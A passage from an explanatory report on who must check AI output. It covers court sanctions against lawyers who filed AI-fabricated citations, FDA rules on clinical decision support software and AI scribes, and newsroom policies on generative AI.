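| Removal or suspension | In *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, the judge removed a lawyer and his firm from the case and suspended him from one federal district for three months |
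| Referral to a licensing body | In *Heimkes*, the judge recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practice |
| Loss of the case | Default judgment against Feldman's client in *Flycatcher* |

### What raises a penalty

In *Flycatcher*, Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of many defendants in a toy company's trademark suit. In June 2025 he filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed him a list of the errors and asked him to tell the court. Feldman asked MacMull to check a replacement draft, then falsely claimed that he had already notified the court.

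When Failla ordered him to explain, Feldman compared himself to the scribes of an ancient library and quoted *Fahrenheit 451*. He also attributed to *Mata* a quotation that came from a law firm's article about the case. While waiting for his hearing, he submitted another brief that cited a nonexistent case. He testified that he had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review and had not checked the citations himself, although he knew of a law library where he could use Westlaw and Lexis.

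Failla wrote that she objected to Feldman's refusal to verify his filings and his unwillingness to tell the truth about them, not to the use of AI. Before imposing a penalty that ends a case, courts in her circuit consider whether the lawyer acted in bad faith, harmed others, showed a pattern of misconduct, corrected the mistake, and is likely to repeat it. All five factors counted against Feldman. Failla entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defenses.

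This is the hardest part of the order to defend. Failla did not find that Affable had any part in the false citations, and a client is poorly placed to check a legal brief. An award of fees against Feldman could also have repaid the other parties without deciding the case. But the Supreme Court has long held that clients cannot escape the consequences of what their lawyers do, and Failla considered lesser sanctions before rejecting them on the ground that warnings had failed to stop Feldman.

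In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, for filing briefs with more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. The count excluded typing errors and anything that was only arguably false. Their client, Glenn Whiting, had sued the city of Athens, Tennessee, over an incident at its 2022 fireworks show. The court did not sanction him because it had no evidence that he took part in the misconduct.

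Irion and Egli refused to answer the court's questions. They replied that the order was void because no judge had signed it, and accused the court of harassing them. Bush counted both the refusal and the accusation against them. He also noted that they were then appealing earlier sanctions and that both had been disciplined before for a lack of candor. A federal district court had suspended Irion for five years in August 2025 for lying to it.

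The court fined each lawyer $15,000, and some accounts of the case give the combined figure of $30,000. It also ordered them to pay double the city's costs and all of its legal fees on appeal, which came to another $30,000 or more. Bush explained that the misconduct covered three appeals and that smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate" to stop other lawyers.

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, the penalties totaled about $110,000. Joanne Couvrette had sued two of her brothers over their family's winery. Her side's three briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases and contained eight fabricated quotations, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. Other reports give different numbers, partly because they count different things. Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) refers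 to more than 20 fake citations and quotes, apparently by adding the two kinds together. Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), a guide by a company that sells legal data, identifies three more invented quotations, which were attributed to nonexistent cases and which the judge did not penalize separately.

Judge Mark Clarke set the fine using an Oregon appeals court's rates of $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. The fine for fifteen false citations and eight false quotations was $15,500. He added $94,704.38 for the opposing side's legal fees, so most of the total was compensation. The lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, had to pay the fine and 85% of the fees.

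Fixed fines make penalties predictable, but a lawyer may decide that they are worth paying. Clarke added the fees for this reason, observing that "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living." The appeals court that set the fixed amounts does not apply them mechanically. In March 2026 it reduced a $16,500 fine to $10,000 for William Ghiorso, a lawyer who had serious health problems, according to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases breaks down how errors*. Vaquill AI adds that Ghiorso had explained the errors in detail and introduced new office procedures.

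Brigandi made his position worse when he tried to correct the false citations. After the defendants pointed them out, he filed new briefs that omitted the invented cases but kept the legal claims they had supported. Clarke called this an attempted cover-up. A reader of the new briefs would have had no citation to check and no sign that one had been removed.

Clarke also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims permanently. Rule 11 does not allow a judge to make a client with a lawyer pay money for a bad legal argument, but Clarke could still dismiss the claims. The defendants argued that Couvrette, who had often represented herself in court, had probably used AI to draft the briefs, and neither she nor Brigandi offered any evidence to the contrary. The evidence was circumstantial, but it gave Clarke a reason that Failla did not have for punishing the client. Couvrette and her fellow plaintiffs have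 appealed. In July 2026 Brigandi told the court that he had never used AI, which could be true even if Couvrette had.

### Invented witnesses in New Mexico

Stephen Aarons, a lawyer appealing his client's murder conviction, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated trial transcript and other material, expecting what he called "a bulletproof summary." The brief he filed included testimony from witnesses who did not exist. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

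A checker can find an invented witness only by comparing the brief with the trial record, which is much slower than looking up a case in a legal database. The danger to the client was also much greater than in *Couvrette*, because Oscar Sandoval is serving a life sentence and his appeal depended on an accurate account of his trial.

Even so, Aarons's fine was about a third of Brigandi's. This may be because judges often set penalties by the number of false statements, the cost to the opponent and the lawyer's behavior afterwards, rather than by what the client stood to lose. The New Mexico justices did say that Aarons had shown a lack of remorse and of concern for his client. Aarons told Reuters that he was remorseful and had not understood how far AI could invent facts. Sandoval's appeal continues with a public defender.

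### England's *Ayinde* judgment

English courts have no equivalent of Rule 11 for legal arguments. They rely on a lawyer's professional duty not to mislead the court, which the High Court enforced in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Sarah Forey, a very junior barrister, had cited five nonexistent cases for a client seeking housing. She denied using AI to find them, but the court did not accept her explanation.

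Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the judgment, decided that Forey's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings. The court did not start them, partly because Forey was inexperienced and questions about her training and supervision remained unanswered. It referred her to her regulator instead. Sharp warned that the leniency set no precedent.

The judgment also covered a second case, in which a solicitor had filed research his client had done with AI. Of the 45 cases cited in the documents, 18 did not exist. The solicitor admitted he had not checked them and apologized, and the court referred him to his regulator too. Sharp listed penalties ranging from public criticism to a referral to the police. She wrote that guidance alone had not been enough and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical steps to make lawyers follow it.

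### What lowers a penalty, and whether penalties are too severe

Admitting the error promptly seems to help lawyers more than anything else. Buchalter, a large law firm, filed a brief in federal court in Oregon with one invented case and another that was partly wrong. The associate responsible admitted the error, the firm promised to train its lawyers, and the judge imposed no formal sanction, according to ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*. Amarsingh also admitted what she had done. The Tenth Circuit thanked her for her candor but still fined her and referred her to the authorities in Maryland.

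Several courts have said directly that a lawyer's dishonesty led to a harsher sanction. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have done less if she had accepted responsibility. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit suspended a lawyer from practice before it for six months and said the discipline was so severe because of repeated failures of candor.

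These cases don't show exactly how much honesty reduces a sanction. Buchalter had two bad citations and Brigandi had 23 false items, so their sanctions would still have differed somewhat if both had been equally honest. Courts also have good reason not to forgive every prompt apology, since a lawyer could then file unchecked briefs and apologize whenever an opponent noticed. It makes sense to punish a false explanation more than a false citation, because a lie forces the court to investigate, but courts still have to penalize the failure to check.

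A lawyer may also suffer serious consequences outside the courtroom. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense*, the judge found that Renfer had knowingly filed fabricated quotations and had not been candid. He wrote that this would ordinarily justify serious sanctions, but issued only a reprimand because Renfer had already suffered professional consequences, including the loss of his job.

Some lawyers think courts have gone too far. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach* criticizes the move from fines to public penalties that can end a career. Its example is *Johnson v. Dunn*, in which a federal judge in Alabama sanctioned three experienced lawyers over five erroneous citations. Judges also disagree about how severe sanctions should be. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) describes an Alabama Supreme Court case in which the majority dismissed an appeal, fined the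 lawyer and referred the matter for discipline, while other judges on the court found this too harsh.

### Opponents, colleagues and judges

Courts have started to expect lawyers to catch fabricated citations in their opponents' filings. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations. It refused to make him also pay his opponents' legal fees, because their lawyers had not alerted the court to the fabrications and apparently had not noticed them. According to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*, a Minnesota judge later wrote that lawyers must do a "basic cite-check" of their opponents' cases, but did not sanction the lawyer who had not done one.

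A lawyer already has to answer the other side's arguments, and reading the cases they cite is part of that work. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, objects that sanctions on lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a "slippery slope." Cost also matters, because the innocent side's client pays for the extra checking. *Noland* is a fairly mild form of the duty, since the opponent lost a possible benefit but did not have to pay a penalty.

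Opponents also miss citation errors. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight instances of bad authority in a motion by the company IBSpot.com, including inaccurate quotations and cases that did not support the point. The court waited to see what the other side would file before ordering an explanation. The opponent used no false citations, but it flagged only one nonexistent quotation.

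**Local counsel.** A lawyer from another state often needs a local lawyer in order to appear in a case. Timothy Murphy, the local counsel in *Couvrette*, protested that he "did not write, review, research, sign or submit" the briefs. Clarke faulted him for this, because the district's rules required local counsel to "meaningfully participate." Murphy had to pay 15% of the fees, or $14,205.66. Clarke added that local counsel must do more than lend their name, but ordinarily do not have to verify the lead lawyer's citations themselves.

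A Delaware judge found three lawyers at fault for AI-generated authorities but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. The third, local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

**Law firms.** Supervisors are also responsible for what junior lawyers file. In the New York case *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.* (2026), a lawyer who had joined the profession only in 2024 had apparently copied AI-generated text into a brief. Judge Linda Kevins fined her and her supervisor, who said he did not know how to use AI, $1,000 each and ordered their firm to pay $8,000 in fees and expenses. In a Chicago case, a judge ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and the firm to pay $49,500.

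Firms have more money than junior lawyers and can decide who checks each filing, but a firm's policy may not be enough to prevent false filings. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a federal case in Mississippi, a junior lawyer and her two supervisors had all attended a course on the ethics of AI. The firm tightened its policy after the first false filing, but the junior lawyer broke the new policy too. In all, she produced at least ten filings with false material. The judge removed all three lawyers from the case and ordered the firm to audit its work.

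Rule 11 applies to people who present papers to a court, so it does not cover judges' own orders. In a California dispute over custody of a dog, one side's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer didn't notice they were fake and repeated them in a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. The appeals court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on fake cases, but let the result stand because the appealing party had supplied the draft.

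Judges' staff have also used AI. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors. They later told Senator Charles Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Neither order had gone through the judge's usual review. A false citation in a court order may be more dangerous than one in a brief, because people have to obey the order and other courts may rely on it. The remedies are correction, appeal and judicial discipline, but the judge does not pay the losing side's fees.

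### Should lawyers sign a separate certificate?

In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filings to include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited," according to UNC Law Library. New York's looser Part 161, which took effect on June 1, allows lawyers to use AI without disclosing it. It also offers a model rule, which individual judges may adopt, requiring lawyers to review their filings carefully and make sure nothing in them is fabricated.

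The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a rule that would have made lawyers certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text. In 2024 it decided against the rule and reminded lawyers that they already had to check their filings. Two years later, it used its existing powers to sanction the lawyer in *Fletcher*.

One argument for a certificate is that it gives fair warning. In *McCarthy v. DEA*, the Third Circuit only reprimanded a lawyer for misleading summaries and erroneous citations, because the court had never cautioned lawyers about unverified AI research. A dissenting judge thought no warning was necessary. Lawyers should know without being told that they must read the cases they cite, but self-represented litigants may never have heard of Rule 11. A plain statement above the signature line would at least make clear what they are promising.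 It could also make dishonesty easier to prove, since the court would only have to compare one specific promise with the filing.

The argument against requiring certification is that a lawyer who ignores one certification can ignore another. The UIC Law Library notes that Couvrette's side had also filed a false certification of a brief's word count. If every filing carries the same sentence, lawyers may stop reading it. A certificate that applies only to AI also requires the court to define AI, and a lawyer who has to disclose using a legitimate tool may avoid it for fear of the judge's reaction.

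Florida's quoted wording avoids that last problem because it applies to the authorities and not to the software. But it may leave a gap, because a lawyer could give the correct citation for a real case that does not support the argument. Whether that case is "accurately cited" depends on how courts read the phrase. Bush's requirement that a lawyer read and verify every citation is clearer on this point.

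Courts could ask for evidence instead of a promise, as the Sixth Circuit did when it told Irion and Egli to supply copies of their authorities from Westlaw or LexisNexis. The source of the copies matters, because Mata's lawyers answered a similar order with opinions that ChatGPT had written. Requiring copies with every brief would make invented cases much harder to file, but it would be expensive for people without subscriptions. Feldman complained about the "walled garden[s]" of the paid databases. That was a poor excuse for a lawyer who had access to a law library, but it could be a real difficulty for someone representing themselves.

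## The duty to verify in medicine: guidance on clinical use

Checking a suggested diagnosis takes more work than looking up a cited case, because the doctor must compare the diagnosis with the patient's symptoms, history and test results, and decide whether the evidence behind it applies to that patient. Medical guidance still relies mainly on a duty to verify, as American courts do. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, adopted the position that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions on its own.

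Regulators apply a similar principle to the software itself. A clinician who can see why a program recommends a drug, and has time to disagree, can stop a bad recommendation before it reaches the patient. Otherwise, somebody needs to test the program beforehand. The US Congress wrote this distinction into the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The act exempts some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient's care, from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the rest, and can require a company to show that a device is safe and effective before selling it.

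### The four criteria

Software is exempt from device regulation only if it meets all four of the act's criteria. The FDA explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which does not bind courts or companies but tells developers what to expect. Each example below concerns only one criterion, so a tool in the middle column could still fail another.

| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
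|---|---|---|
| 1. The software does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor | Uses a single blood glucose result from the patient's record | Analyzes repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| 2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines | Matches a patient's diagnosis to treatment guidelines | Uses genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation |
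| 3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional | Gives a doctor a ranked list of arthritis treatments | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient to take |
| 4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so not rely primarily on the software | Ranks cancer drugs and supplies the studies behind the ranking | Ranks depression treatments without supplying the full studies |

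Criterion 4 makes the duty to verify a rule about product design. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining what the software is for, which patient information it uses, and how they built and tested it. The software should also alert the clinician to missing or unexpected data.

The last row of the table compares two tools that search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments for a particular patient. The cancer tool identifies the studies that best match the patient, provides the full reports and summarizes the strength of each study. The depression tool does not provide the full reports or identify the closest matches, so the FDA regards it as a device. In another FDA example, a company has trained a tool on 100,000 cases to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Despite this large training set, the tool fails criterion 4, partly because the doctor cannot tell which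 variables most influenced the suggestion.

The FDA also holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet criterion 4, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device even if it displays every measurement behind the alert. This means the FDA, and not only the clinician, has to consider whether the alarm works. The classification does not ban the alarm, which may save lives because it is fast.

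### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the current guidance on January 6, 2026, without first asking for public comment. The guidance replaced a 2022 version, and the FDA reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a law blog post by Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), quotes Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, as saying the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation."

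The most important change concerns software that gives a doctor a single answer instead of a list of options. Under the 2022 guidance, such software was a device. The FDA still says that a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction fails criterion 3, but it now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program can recommend one particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

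The law firm Covington argues that the old position was hard to follow in practice, since it seemed to make developers list several options even when only one was suitable. Adding inferior treatments to a list does little for the patient, but a list can remind a doctor of alternatives they would otherwise have to think of unaided. Covington also points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate." This is a particular problem for language models, because the model that the doctor is supposed to check may also be the one deciding that there is only one reasonable option.

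Lawyers describe the new policy differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an alert from another law firm, states that software that gives a single recommendation can now be "non-device" software. Gonzalez and Newberger, who read the guidance more closely, say that these tools still fail criterion 3 and that the FDA is choosing not to regulate them. The result for developers is the same for now, but the FDA could reverse that choice without any change in the law.

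The FDA relaxed its position on risk scores in the same way. In 2022 it said that a program giving the probability of a specific disease failed criterion 3. It now tolerates some of these programs, including one that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It will still regulate a program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours. The guidance gives no general cut-off between 24 hours and the longer periods it allows, such as 90 days after a lung transplant.

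Developers can also give clinicians a less detailed account of how their software works. The FDA now asks them to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the reader. This makes sense if doctors are meant to read the explanation, but a shorter one may leave out what a skeptical doctor would want to know. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome much of the revision but question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses from software that nobody has properly validated. Developers are supposed to describe their validation studies, but the FDA does not review those studies before doctors start using an exempt tool.

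### One report, two tools

Suppose a radiologist examines a mammogram and records a "BI-RADS category 4 lesion," a suspicious finding on the standard scale for breast imaging. A language model drafts a summary of the radiologist's notes for the patient's report and recommends a biopsy. It links the finding to the radiologist's sentence in the notes and the recommendation to a clinical guideline, so the radiologist can check the draft against both, correct it and sign it.

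The FDA gives almost the same example. It would tolerate software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings, including a specific diagnostic recommendation, as long as a professional reviews, revises and finalizes the draft. The recommendation must be based on clinical guidelines, and the software must meet every criterion except the third.

Now suppose that a second tool produces the same summary, word for word, but finds the lesion by analyzing the mammogram itself. This tool is a device because it fails criterion 1, according to the FDA presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). A link to the guideline would show that a category 4 lesion calls for a biopsy, but not that the lesion is there or that the software has not missed another one.

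The radiologist can also check the second tool by looking at the mammogram, but this would mean reading the whole image again, which is much of the work the tool was supposed to save. The image also would not show why the software reached its conclusion. A family doctor or a patient could not do this check at all. The legal line only roughly follows what a clinician can check, because Criterion 1 depends on what the software analyzes, regardless of the user's skill. According to the American College of Radiology's *CMS NCD Updates and Coding Revisions*, online services that interpret medical images for consumers also generally fall under the FDA.

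Faruq and Deoras include a third version, which works from the radiologist's notes but fails criterion 2 because it draws on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. Criterion 2 may be the hardest for a general-purpose language model to meet, because the model's answer can reflect anything in its training text as well as the guideline it cites. A developer could use retrieval to restrict the model to approved guidelines, but would still have to show that the model followed them.

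### What the FDA has not settled about chatbots

The 2026 guidance mentions "AI/ML techniques" once, as one of several methods a developer might describe to clinicians. It does not mention language models or chatbots. Covington notes that the FDA has therefore not explained how it will treat medical chatbots for clinicians, or AI-written prescription renewals and referral letters.

The criteria are hard to apply to these products. Almost all of the FDA's examples have one purpose and a known set of inputs, but a doctor might ask a chatbot about a drug interaction and then about a patient who seems to be having a stroke. The first question could meet all four criteria, but the second is urgent and so fails the fourth. The legal test depends on what the developer intends, so a company might say that its chatbot is only for questions that can wait, but doctors might not respect that limit.

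The FDA regards software that gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, although it chooses not to enforce the rules against some lower-risk products. Before 2022 it proposed more leniency for certain patient tools, but it left this out of its 2022 and 2026 guidance. It has not clearly said what separates a tolerated symptom checker from a regulated medical adviser. People also ask general-purpose chatbots for medical help whether or not the company advertises it, a problem that also complicates bans on AI therapy.

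In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including language models. It suggested judging risk by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be and how far the software goes beyond giving information. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels for the second factor: giving information without directing the user, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. People have fewer chances to catch a mistake as the software moves up this scale. *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that tools for patients may need stronger controls because patients are less able to recognize errors.

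The paper does not say which uses of generative AI make a product a device. It also changes no policy, and the FDA's web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency had received hundreds of comments by early November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that a formal policy could be months or years away. For earlier kinds of AI, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and issued the main guidance several years later.

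### Who must check, and who is liable

Device rules do not determine who is liable when a patient is harmed. A doctor who follows bad advice from a program exempt from those rules can still face a malpractice claim, and the exemption is no defense. Professional bodies and health authorities have tried different ways of dividing the work of checking, and sometimes the liability.

In October 2026 the AMA published a framework on liability for clinical AI. In the UK, the General Medical Council (GMC) disciplines doctors under the general standards in *Good medical practice*, which it revised in 2024. NHS England issued guidance in April 2025 on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software. The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance in January 2024 on large multimodal models,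 which are language models that can also handle material such as images.

| Body | What needs checking | Who checks | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | The recommendation, using information such as its data sources and the strength of the evidence | The physician | Physicians, developers and health systems share responsibility |
| GMC | Clinical decisions, and the accuracy of patient records | The doctor | The doctor answers to the GMC; courts decide on compensation |
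| NHS England | Draft notes, and the scribe's safety before a hospital or practice adopts it | The clinician checks the notes; the supplier and the NHS organization assess safety | NHS organizations may be liable; there is little case law |
| MHRA | Whether software is safe and performs as intended | The manufacturer, with an outside assessor for higher-risk products | The manufacturer answers to the MHRA for meeting device rules |
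| WHO | Performance before release and after wide deployment | Regulators and independent auditors | Governments should set the rules, and could consider no-fault compensation |

The GMC's approach resembles that of courts that apply Rule 11 to AI. Doctors must keep accurate records, so a doctor who signs a false note is responsible for it even if a scribe wrote it. This approach is simple and covers any new tool, but it puts the duty to check on the person at the end of the process. The MHRA and WHO place more of the checking earlier, with people who can test a product on many cases.

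NHS England distinguished AI scribes that only transcribe speech from those that use generative AI to summarize it. It expected those that summarize to count as medical devices, at least in Class I, the lowest-risk class. A summary requires choices about what matters, and a clinician may later treat the patient based on those choices. But Class I status offers limited reassurance, because manufacturers in that class generally assess their own products.

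American rules on scribes are less clear. Covington notes that the FDA has previously classed some clinical documentation software as administrative support, and such software would not need to meet the four criteria. The radiology example suggests that a tool moves into decision support when it adds a diagnosis to the notes. A scribe that writes "patient reports chest pain on exertion" might therefore fall under different rules from one that adds "probable angina", even if the difference is a setting in the same product.

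**Sharing liability.** The AMA would divide responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). It is also concerned about indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. A hospital that makes this promise to a software company could have to pay for the company's mistake.

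There is a good case for dividing liability by what each party can control. A physician can notice that a recommended drug conflicts with a patient's allergy, but cannot know that a developer replaced the underlying model last week with one that handles kidney disease less well. A health system chooses the tool and sets the schedule, so it bears some responsibility if its doctors have no time to check. The AMA has an interest in limiting physicians' liability, but this argument does not depend on it. The main drawback may be for injured patients, who could have to sue three parties and work out which of them was at fault. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes the framework, which does not bind courts, as the association's view of how the parties should share responsibility.

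### Can a clinician check in the time available?

For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, spending three minutes checking an AI draft for each one adds an hour of work. Reading the studies behind every recommendation would take far longer. Even with enough time, a doctor cannot follow how a language model reached its answer, because the answer comes from calculations with billions of numbers. The model can write an explanation on request, but the explanation may not describe what produced the answer. On this view, the review that criterion 4 requires rarely happens, and the clinician's signature mainly determines who is blamed for errors.

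The FDA partly accepts this objection, since it excludes urgent decisions from the exemption. It reasons that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. A clinician may then follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA's only cited evidence is a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. The paper's age does not make it wrong, but one paper is thin support for a rule that affects so much software, and newer experiments with clinicians are a better test. Covington adds that the FDA has never explained when a decision becomes time-critical. The FDA's rule also does not address routine appointments that leave very little time.

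Defenders of clinician review can reply that a doctor does not need to understand the model's calculations. Doctors judge a colleague's advice by its reasons and evidence, without knowing what happened in the colleague's brain. If a tool recommends a drug for high blood pressure and cites a guideline the doctor uses every week, the doctor may need only a few seconds to see whether the recommendation follows from it. The AMA asks for graded evidence and data sources in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, and these would help doctors judge recommendations in the same way.

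This reply is convincing for narrow tasks where the doctor already knows the sources. It is less convincing for a rare disease, when the doctor most needs help and is least able to judge the answer quickly. A doctor who confirms only that the cited guideline exists will also miss any misrepresentation of what it says.

Drafts from AI scribes are easier to verify in one respect, because the clinician was in the room and can compare the draft with a fresh memory of the conversation. That advantage shrinks if the clinician leaves 20 drafts until the evening. Omissions are still hard to catch with any of these tools. The FDA's advice to flag missing data would help when information is absent from the patient's record, but not when the model left out something the record contained.

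## The duty to verify in news: newsroom policies

Journalists in the United States and Britain don't need a license, so no public body can take one away for publishing a chatbot's fabrications. People can sue over false statements that damage their reputation, and a regulator, Ofcom, oversees British broadcasters. But an invented quotation that doesn't damage the supposed speaker's reputation will rarely lead to a lawsuit. The duty to verify in news therefore comes mostly from each newsroom's own rules, and the usual penalties are a published correction, a lost job and the loss of readers' trust.

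The profession's shared rules have little force. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, drafted a revision of its century-old ethics code in 2026, partly because of AI. Noveck (2026) reports in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* that the code is still voluntary and unenforceable. The Press Council of South Africa's *Guidance note on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is not binding either, and nobody can base a complaint on it.

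### What four newsrooms require

Most newsrooms with AI policies ban generative AI for writing and for creating images, according to *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), a set of interviews in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). The table compares four large outlets. The Guardian's rules come from Guardian News & Media's *Editorial code of practice and guidance* (2026), as amended in March, and Bloomberg's come from its head of editorial standards, who spoke to CJR. The BBC's ban comes from Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance*, and its rules on review and labels come from *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026). The Associated Press (AP) has changed its rules several times, and its row combines the most recent accounts.

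| Outlet | Forbidden uses | Approval or review | What readers must be told | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | Replacing journalists' expertise | A senior duty editor approves any significant use | Any significant use | The journalist |
| AP | Replacing original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgment | A journalist reviews all output | That AI translated a story | AP's journalists |
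| BBC | Factual research and news stories | A person reviews the output | That content is AI-generated | The BBC, with Ofcom as outside regulator |
| Bloomberg News | Writing or editing a story from scratch | A person oversees everything before publication | Any significant use | Each journalist, for every word they publish |

The Guardian's code in Britain requires a senior duty editor, meaning the editor-in-chief or the holder of one of four other senior posts, to approve significant use of AI. The same editors must approve undercover reporting and any digitally altered photograph, so significant AI use counts as an exception that somebody senior has to justify. However, the code does not define "significant." A reporter who asks a model to pull quotations from a long document might consider this routine and never tell an editor. *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust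 and in-house tools* gives illustrative images and data analysis as examples of significant use, which the newspaper discloses in a footnote. All Guardian journalists must also take AI training.

AP at first told its journalists not to use ChatGPT for publishable content and to treat AI output as "unvetted source material" (Barrett, *Standards around generative AI*, 2023). It later tested models for translating stories into Spanish, summarizing them and suggesting headlines, with a journalist editing the results, according to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*. By July 2026 it also allowed AI use for early-stage research and document summaries, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). The details may have changed again, since White's *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (2026) lists an October announcement from AP about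 its AI standards.

The earlier changes are easier to defend than the later ones because an editor can compare a translation or summary of an AP story with text that AP has already checked. When a reporter uses AI for early research, there is no checked text to compare it with. AP still requires reporters to verify sources themselves, but a reporter may not think to look for a fact that the model left out. The BBC uses AI for summaries, editing and translation but has told staff not to use it for factual research.

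**Disclosure.** AP labels translations because they can change a story considerably. The Austin Chronicle, a Texas weekly, promises to tell readers about any "meaningful" use of AI, but considers its reporters' use of AI for translation and transcription too common to mention. Editors also disagree about what readers want to know. Cynthia Tu of Sahan Journal, a nonprofit newsroom in Minnesota, told CJR that readers react worse when the outlet mentions AI without explaining how and why it was used. Martin Schori, formerly of the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, thinks most readers care only whether a journalist makes the bigger decisions and who is responsible. Both views are impressions rather than measurements. Labels can't do much for accuracy, because they describe how a newsroom produced the text, not whether anybody checked it.

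### Human copy only, or checked AI drafts?

CityBeat, a news outlet in Cincinnati, publishes no text that AI has written or edited. People edit every online article twice and every print article at least four times. CityBeat objects that AI writing is "dull, unoriginal and prone to errors and bias," which is a reason to revisit the ban if the writing improves. The science magazine Undark's slightly looser *Artificial Intelligence Policy* lets contributors use AI to brainstorm or as a research aid, but they must do the reporting, sourcing and writing themselves. Undark's research team then checks the facts, and the magazine will not invite back anyone who submits work that AI substantially produced.

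A better argument for human copy, from the Guardian's code, is that readers are entitled to expect the person named on a story to have written it. That argument would still apply if models became more accurate. Human copy is also easier to verify, because reporters usually know whether a sentence they wrote came from an interview, a document or a guess. When they receive a finished draft, they have to trace each sentence back to its source, and a sentence with no source reads just as well as the others.

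Other newsrooms accept AI-generated copy if a journalist checks it. Reuters uses automation to speed up its financial reporting, and its journalists verify all AI-generated content before publication, according to Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi. Company results suit this method because the figures are easy to check. If a draft reports that revenue rose 4% to $2.1 billion, an editor can compare both figures with the company's announcement in seconds. A committee chaired by the editor in chief also meets monthly to test the AI tools against the agency's standards, and can shut one down if something goes wrong.

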